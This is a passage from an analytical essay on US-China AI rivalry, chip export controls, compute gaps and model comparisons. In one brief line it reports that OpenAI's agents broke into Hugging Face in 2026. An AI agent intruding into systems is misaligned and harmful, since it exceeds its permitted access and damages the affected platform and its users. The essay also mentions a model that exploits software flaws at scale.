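Wang's treatment of "cognitive warfare", the use of technology to influence how people think, differs more sharply between audiences. In the Polish speech, Wang presents it as something others do to "us". In a 2026 paper for a Chinese journal on think tanks, Wang and Ding Zhuang, a colleague at the institute, also describe it as a Western weapon against China, but the paper's title also refers to building a "cognitive warfare system with Chinese characteristics".

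### The *China Daily* article in two languages

Shen Yujing, deputy director of the institute's macroeconomic research department, and Dong Jimeng, an intern, write in a much calmer style. They describe China and the United States as the two leaders in AI and propose that the two help developing countries build AI capacity, guard against the technology's risks together, and use it on problems such as climate change and disease. Neither version of the article contains the word "hegemony".

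The institute labels its Chinese text a translation of the English original, but the two differ in several places.

| Subject | Chinese version | English version |
|---|---|---|
| US AI Action Plan | Stresses tighter chip export controls to protect America's "absolute" lead | Sets a course "to cement US dominance in AI"; no mention of chip controls |
| White House science report of July 2026 | Wants to revive the model of the Manhattan and Apollo projects, with national goals set by the government | Wants an overhaul of the research system |
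| China's AI engineers | The largest pool in the world | One of the largest |
| Importance of AI | Grasping it "directly determines" a country's place in future competition | Will help shape the balance of power |

The most important difference is that the English text omits the chip controls, which Shen and Dong connect in the Chinese text with an American wish to stay far ahead. The English text still mentions that wish. It also includes material that the Chinese lacks, such as official sources for the figures on engineers and data and a request that both sides "abandon zero-sum thinking". Ordinary newspaper editing could explain all of these changes. But the institute wrote the headline for its own Chinese post, and it put the gap of "only 2.7%" between the two countries' best models before the appeal for cooperation.

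### What 2.7 per cent and 26 to 22 measure

Shen and Dong take the 2.7 per cent from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, and call it a gap in "comprehensive performance". In the 2025 edition, Stanford measured the gap between the best American and Chinese models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between answers from two unnamed models. The American lead there fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. The 2.7 per cent is probably the same kind of measure, in which case the gap had grown slightly since the 2025 edition.

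A percentage gap of this sort is hard to interpret because the website turns people's choices into ratings, like those of chess players, and only the difference between two ratings matters. If the best American model had a rating of 1,500, a lead of 2.7 per cent would be about 40 points. With a difference of *d* points, the stronger model's expected share of wins is 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), which for 40 points is about 56 per cent. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave that prediction unchanged but shrink the gap to 1.6 per cent. So the figure would mean that users only slightly preferred the American model's answers, not that the Chinese model could do 97.3 per cent of what the American one could. It would also be weak evidence of how the models compare on long or specialised tasks that a casual user cannot judge.

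The other comparison comes from an Oxford University study, *AI Compute Sovereignty*, which lists 26 major AI computing hubs in the United States and 22 in China. Each hub counts once, whether it has a few thousand chips or hundreds of thousands, and whether the chips are old or new. Shen and Dong use these figures to support a statement about the scale of computing centres and stocks of high-end chips, but a count of hubs measures neither. Estimates of computing capacity put the United States much further ahead. The count does support their more modest claim that the two countries have many more hubs than most others.

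### The official line after the May 2026 summit

Three months before the *China Daily* article appeared, Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met in Beijing and agreed to start a government dialogue on AI, which would resume an earlier effort. Officials first met in Geneva in May 2024, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, a Tsinghua University report (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). That November, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons.

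Official messaging did not simply soften after the May summit, so the summit may not explain Shen and Dong's mild tone. In June, People's Daily Online (2026) welcomed the dialogue and called for cooperation, but in the same article it accused American companies and politicians of smearing Chinese AI to justify containment. Ng and Chan (2026) report in *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* that Xi called in July for a global effort to govern AI and repeated China's objection to the "overstretching" of national security. Cai's attack on "digital hegemony" also appeared after the summit.

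The choice between the two tones seems to depend partly on the outlet. Lu Chuanying of Tongji University told People's Daily Online that American lobbyists were running smear campaigns to promote decoupling. His chapter of the Tsinghua report, published the same month, uses academic language to compare American and Chinese approaches to artificial general intelligence. Wang combined the two messages before the summit. In December 2024, CGTN's *The future of parallel globalization* presented him as discussing both a high-tech cold war and possible cooperation on climate change. One article by two of his colleagues is therefore weak evidence that the institute has changed its mind.

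Shen and Dong stay well within the official position. They repeat Beijing's formula of "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits", though they mention neither the new dialogue nor China's own governance initiatives. Their proposals are also vaguer than those from Tsinghua. Xiao Qian, for example, suggests joint discussions on safety testing and better communication about major AI incidents, and she considers cyberattacks and biological misuse the most worrying risks. But she asks only Washington to change its mindset.

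Wang's *Vedomosti* interview comes closer to departing from the official line. People's Daily Online blames the United States for dividing the world's technology governance into blocs and presents China as the champion of openness. Wang also blames the United States, but he treats the division as a fact and advises Russia to bind itself to the Chinese side. His remark about high-end chips is also less confident than most official writing. He differs from Beijing in his forecast and his candour, but he still takes its side and criticises no Chinese policy on AI or chips.

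## The American case for the controls and the evidence on each dispute

Defenders of the chip controls agree with Wang Wen that AI will help decide which countries are powerful, but they disagree about what would follow if China took the lead. Feith (2026) gives the fullest recent statement of their case in *AI and the American Dream*, testimony to the Senate. Feith is a fellow of the conservative Hudson Institute and worked on China policy at the State Department in the first Trump administration.

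Feith argues that AI gives states a new kind of power over individuals. In war it helps them find and kill particular people, as Israel did when it struck dozens of Iranian military and nuclear leaders in one night in 2025. At home it lets a government combine data on a person's face, voice, movements and purchases with their medical records. He expects Beijing to use this power without the courts and elections that restrain democracies, and to sell the tools abroad. He also cites Ukraine's drone attack on Russian bombers, but this is a weak argument for chip controls because drones use small processors and the controls target data-centre chips.

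Cyberattacks make a better case for the controls. Anthropic's Mythos model, announced in April 2026, can find and exploit unknown software flaws on a large scale. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a study by Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) for the consultancy Rhodium Group, reports that Zhou Hongyi, head of the Chinese security company 360, said this left China under "one-way transparency". He meant that Americans could now see the flaws in Chinese systems while China could not see those in American systems. Mythos gained this skill through general improvement, without special training in hacking. If dangerous abilities arise this way, refusing chips only to the Chinese army would achieve little, since a civilian laboratory could train the same model.

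Defenders of the controls focus on compute because they think it is what China lacks most. Feith grants that China has excellent engineers, plenty of energy and a government willing to spend. But a few companies in the United States and allied countries make advanced chips and the machines used to produce them. A newer argument concerns AI that helps to build its successors. Rhodium Group's December 2026 note *Recursive Self-Denial* describes the view of Anthropic and others that such AI could soon give the leader a decisive advantage. If it is also dangerous enough to justify slowing down, they say, the United States can safely do so only if China does too.

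### Security or dominance

When the Commerce Department announced the October 2022 rules, it said China was using advanced chips to build weapons, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. But three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough, and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips.

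President Trump's officials are blunter. The AI Action Plan opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI, and compares it to the space race. On its website, the Bureau of Industry and Security includes economic objectives and "strategic technology leadership" in its mission, alongside national security. Wang can therefore cite official statements as evidence that Washington wants to stay ahead.

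Defenders of the controls would reply that leadership is part of security. Congress took this position in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which states that national security requires the United States to keep its lead in science, technology and manufacturing. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the controls are mainly about advanced AI and only secondarily about semiconductors. On this view, a large lead is what protects the United States. But that lead also exposes China, as Zhou's remark about Mythos illustrates, so a Chinese reader can accept every American fear as sincere and still regard the policy as dominance.

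Washington's actions don't fit neatly with either a purely military aim or an effort to contain China. It licensed a chip in return for 25 per cent of the revenue, which a government worried only about weapons would hardly do. The Trump administration also shelved a rule extending the US blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies after Beijing threatened to retaliate, which is inconsistent with a determination to contain China. Feith also complains that additions to the Entity List in 2026 were on course to be the lowest in a decade. A third motive is to keep China as a dependent customer, though neither Wang's paper nor Feith's testimony describes this as an American aim. In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. His remark supports the institute's suspicions better than most of the evidence Wang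 cites.

Some American critics also think the race is partly a story told by companies. The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, argued in 2023 that large technology firms invoke China to fend off regulation. For example, in 2018 a photographer captured Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a Senate hearing, which told him to say that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies if senators asked about it. Anthropic, whose models compete with Chinese ones, has published an essay on AI leadership in 2028 that urges tighter controls while there is still time to "lock in" the American lead.

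But companies draw opposite conclusions from the race. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that controls push China towards self-reliance and that America would do better to keep it buying American chips. Corporate lobbying may explain why everyone in Washington talks about a race, but not why the government chose a policy that cost the country's most valuable chip company much of its Chinese business.

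Whether the United States and China are in an AI race depends on what counts as winning. Alvin Graylin and Paul Triolo argued in *MIT Technology Review* in January 2025 that neither country could win one. Goujon and colleagues call the idea of locking in a permanent lead a "mythos" and blame it on hubris. They point out that Beijing puts much of its effort into spreading AI through the economy, with a target of 70 per cent penetration by 2027, but they do not think China has given up on the most advanced models. Tang Jie, founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, told his staff in July 2026 that the company was still pursuing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

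Internal government records might one day show why the United States imposed the controls, but a more practical test is whether it would sell chips whose use it could check. One defender of the controls told The Cipher Brief that Nvidia had reportedly built a way to verify where its chips are. If inspectors could also confirm that a Chinese hospital was using its chips for medical scans, and Washington still refused to sell them, the military explanation would look weak. The test does not work for a laboratory training a general-purpose model, because nobody can certify that such a model is harmless. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether a powerful Chinese model is a threat in itself.

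### Whether the controls slowed China's chipmakers

The best evidence that the controls worked comes from before 2022. In 2019 Huawei launched its Ascend 910 AI chip, which TSMC of Taiwan made using a 7-nanometre process. Nvidia's AI chips reached that process only in 2020. The first Trump administration then cut Huawei off from TSMC. It also stopped SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, from receiving an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine that it had reportedly ordered in April 2018. Allen recounts this history in *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* and concludes that SMIC has been stuck at about 7 nanometres for years as a result. He also names Apple, TSMC and Nvidia as major beneficiaries. An institute writer could fairly cite this against his case, though profiting from a policy does not prove that profit was its aim.

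SMIC can make somewhat denser chips with older machines, but the Asia Society estimates that its 5-nanometre-class process costs 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC's and yields about a third as many working chips per wafer. Memory is an even tighter limit. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026. It expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese production grows, but by then Nvidia should be getting far more computation from each gigabyte.

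Chinese executives confirm the shortage. Wang Qi, a vice-president at Tencent's cloud business, said in May 2025 that limited computing resources were the most severe problem. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, had said a year earlier that the problem was the chip bans and that "money has never been the problem for us". Executives can have reasons to exaggerate, such as winning subsidies or excusing a weak product. But Liang reportedly repeated the point on a call with investors in May 2026, when admitting it could have cost him money. Money is also a problem for other Chinese firms. Brookings notes that Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent roughly $80 billion in 2025.

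Good evidence also supports the opposite case, that the controls sped up China's self-reliance. Goujon and colleagues found that sales by China's five largest makers of chip equipment grew at 36 per cent a year over the seven quarters after the second quarter of 2024. Sales in China by the five largest foreign firms shrank by 3 per cent a year, though foreign firms still held about three-quarters of the market. The memory maker YMTC, which Washington blacklisted in 2022, recovered to take 13 per cent of the world market for flash storage by early 2026, and Chinese suppliers now provide more than half of its tools.

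Nvidia told investors that it was "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-centre market, and analysts at Bernstein expect its share of Chinese AI chip sales to fall from 66 per cent in 2024 to about 8 per cent. Beijing is partly responsible for the decline. Tom's Hardware reports that the Chinese government told domestic technology firms to use Nvidia hardware only in their operations abroad.

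Defenders reply that China wanted to replace foreign suppliers anyway. It had pursued self-sufficiency in chips since 2014, and it came to dominate solar panels and batteries without any American controls. These examples show that China can build an industry without controls, but they don't show that controls add no incentive. Allen, who is more careful than most defenders, describes how YMTC and its suppliers assigned more than 800 people to removing American technology in 2019, before any significant controls applied to the company, because they feared controls were coming. American pressure clearly made Chinese firms want local suppliers more, but Allen argues that this doesn't mean those suppliers can make the machines.

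He also asks whether America would increase its lead in nuclear submarines by selling them to China. Beijing would buy them, copy them and keep funding its own shipyards. The comparison works fairly well for chipmaking machines, which Chinese firms take apart, but less well for finished chips. A copied chip design is of little use to a country that cannot manufacture it, and buyers of Nvidia chips come to depend on Nvidia's software.

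The evidence suggests that the controls kept China away from the most advanced manufacturing but gave Chinese firms a protected market for nearly everything less advanced. Wessner (2026) similarly argues in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership.

### How far apart the two countries are in compute

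Estimates of the gap differ widely because they measure different things. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) multiplies the number of chips each company makes by the speed of each chip. It estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million chips in 2026, a quarter of Nvidia's total, and that Huawei's best chip is about a seventh as fast as Nvidia's B300. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) compares two sites instead.

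| What is compared | US lead | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AI firms' spending on data centres, 2025 | 10 to 1 | Goujon and colleagues |
| Installed AI compute, April 2025 | 5 to 1 | Epoch AI estimate in Goujon and colleagues |
| Compute in chips made in 2026, Nvidia and Huawei | About 25 to 1 | Somala and Bye |
| Compute in chips made in 2026, all US output and Huawei | Between 40 and 110 to 1 | Institute for Progress estimate in Feith |
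| SpaceX's Colossus 2 and Huawei's Horinger site | 14 to 1 | Cottier and Bye |

China compares much better on installed compute than on chip production because its installed compute includes many American chips, some bought legally and some smuggled. Feith cites an estimate that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of all the compute in China. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, so the one-third share is rough. Defenders of the controls treat the smuggling as proof that the controls hurt China, while critics treat it as proof that chips still get through, and both can be right.

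The Horinger comparison rests on satellite photographs. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units on Huawei's buildings in Inner Mongolia, worked out how much heat the units could remove, and used that to calculate how much power the computers inside could draw. They used Huawei's estimated sales to judge which chips would fill the racks. They estimated the capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 36,000 and 141,000. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

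Horinger may not be China's largest site, though. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* puts another site in Inner Mongolia, possibly used by ByteDance, at 123,000 H100-equivalents, which would be about 11 per cent of Colossus 2. Either way, comparing single sites does not show how the two countries compare overall.

### Why models can be close when compute is not

Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by three to fourteen months on an index that combines more than 50 tests. Goujon and colleagues report this lag under a heading that describes the two sides as "at parity", a description that also covers how widely people use the models. Stanford's 2.7 per cent gap also makes the two sides look close. It seems odd that a country with a fifth of the compute, or less, is only months behind.

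Part of the answer is that one training run needs only a small share of a country's chips. If Horinger's computers could all work together at 40 per cent of their top speed, they could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about five weeks. That assumption may be too optimistic for Huawei's hardware, but a single Chinese site can clearly train a large model.

Progress in methods also helps labs that are behind, because it can turn a large disadvantage in compute into a modest delay. Suppose that better techniques spread quickly and cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of *g* each year. A lab with 1/*k* of the leader's compute will then reach the leader's current level after log *k* / log *g* years. With a tenfold gap and a sixfold yearly improvement, that is about 15 months.

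Chinese labs have shortened the delay in other ways. They train their models on the answers of American models, which is called distillation, and rent American chips in other countries. They have also made advances of their own. Moonshot AI, for example, reported a new technique that made training about 25 per cent more efficient for less than 2 per cent more computation.

The shortage also shows in the size of Chinese models. Liang told investors that the largest American models used 800 billion parameters, or weights, for each piece of text they processed, while Chinese models used tens of billions. He said that Chinese developers were far from being able to train a model of the American size. He also thought that scarce compute was losing China talent, because researchers learn by running experiments and prefer labs where they can run many. Developers also need chips to serve users. TechNode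 (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend chips at a new data centre to run finished models, but has no current plan to train new ones on them. This is a success for Huawei in the market for running models, but it suggests that Nvidia's chips remain hard to replace for training.

The remote-access rule of November 2026 should help show how much China's models depend on American hardware. The case for the controls will weaken considerably if Chinese labs lose their rented chips in 2027 and still keep up, but defenders of the controls will have the evidence they have lacked if the labs fall further behind.

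The effect on China's self-reliance will take longer to judge. In its December note, Rhodium Group projects the American lead in compute in 2030 under four combinations of policy and Chinese success. With strict enforcement, the United States would have 17 times as much compute as China if China's chip production grows slowly and 5 times as much if it grows fast. With a looser policy, it would have 5 times as much if production grows slowly and 3 times as much if it grows fast. If the critics are entirely right, strict controls would produce fast Chinese growth and loose ones slow growth, so the American lead would be fivefold under either policy. Strict enforcement would then have added nothing to that lead by 2030, and it would have left China with a much stronger chip industry.

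### What other countries can buy

The institute's complaint about hegemony is strongest when it concerns US pressure on countries other than China. Washington's May 2025 warning against using Huawei's Ascend chips claimed a say over sales between a Chinese company and, for example, a Malaysian one. Huawei reportedly tried to sell small numbers of Ascends in Malaysia, Thailand, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and Goujon and colleagues say that these efforts "fizzled" under the threat of an American backlash. Washington has also made trade deals conditional on support for its export controls, as in its October 2025 agreement with Malaysia.

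The American AI Exports Program is the part of the same policy that promotes exports. President Trump created it by executive order in July 2025. Groups of American companies assemble complete packages of chips, data centres, models and applications, and the government supports them with diplomacy and finance. In *AI Exports and the Dream of a “Tech West”*, Fedasiuk (2026) summarises the thinking as being that America should export its compute, "just not to China".

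Buyers have reasons to hesitate. The November rule exempts qualifying American companies from its new licence requirement for Brazil, so a Brazilian firm can need a licence in its own country when its American competitor does not. Rasser (2026) recounts in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that in June 2026 the US government caused two of the most capable American models to go offline worldwide for 18 days. American users lost access too, but unlike foreign buyers, they can vote in US elections.

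Still, American pressure is only part of why so few countries use Chinese chips. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reports that Huawei put off its overseas plans because it could not make enough chips for customers at home. The American controls helped cause that shortage, so Washington has limited other countries' choice both by discouraging buyers and by reducing the number of chips Huawei can export. Even without the pressure, most governments would probably have preferred Nvidia's faster chips.

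Washington has not closed off the choice of Chinese AI models. Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, so anyone can download a model and run it on their own machines, and no government can switch it off later. Chinese developers accounted for 41 per cent of downloads from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in 2025, against 31 per cent for American ones. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but their safety rules blocked its requests. It then contained the attack with a model from Zhipu, a Chinese company.

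These terms are generous, but they may not last. Some Chinese developers already require large commercial users to negotiate a separate licence. Goujon and colleagues expect Beijing to try to use the popularity of its models to make users rely on Chinese devices, services and eventually data centres. This is an American forecast about a rival, but at least one Chinese scholar recommends something similar. Di Dongsheng, a professor of international relations at Renmin University, has advised China to seize AI markets even at a loss. There is no evidence that he speaks for the government or for the Chongyang Institute, which belongs to the same university. But his advice is hard to reconcile with the institute's picture of China as simply sharing its technology, because a seller who accepts losses to win a market usually expects something in return.

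An offer that loses money for the supplier can be an excellent deal for a poor country, provided the country can switch suppliers later. It can replace a downloaded model with little more than some engineering work, but replacing a data centre full of Huawei or Nvidia chips costs billions of dollars and requires the agreement of the new supplier's government. Judging whether the US or China offers equal terms would require reading the contracts for such projects and then seeing what happens to a country that buys from both.
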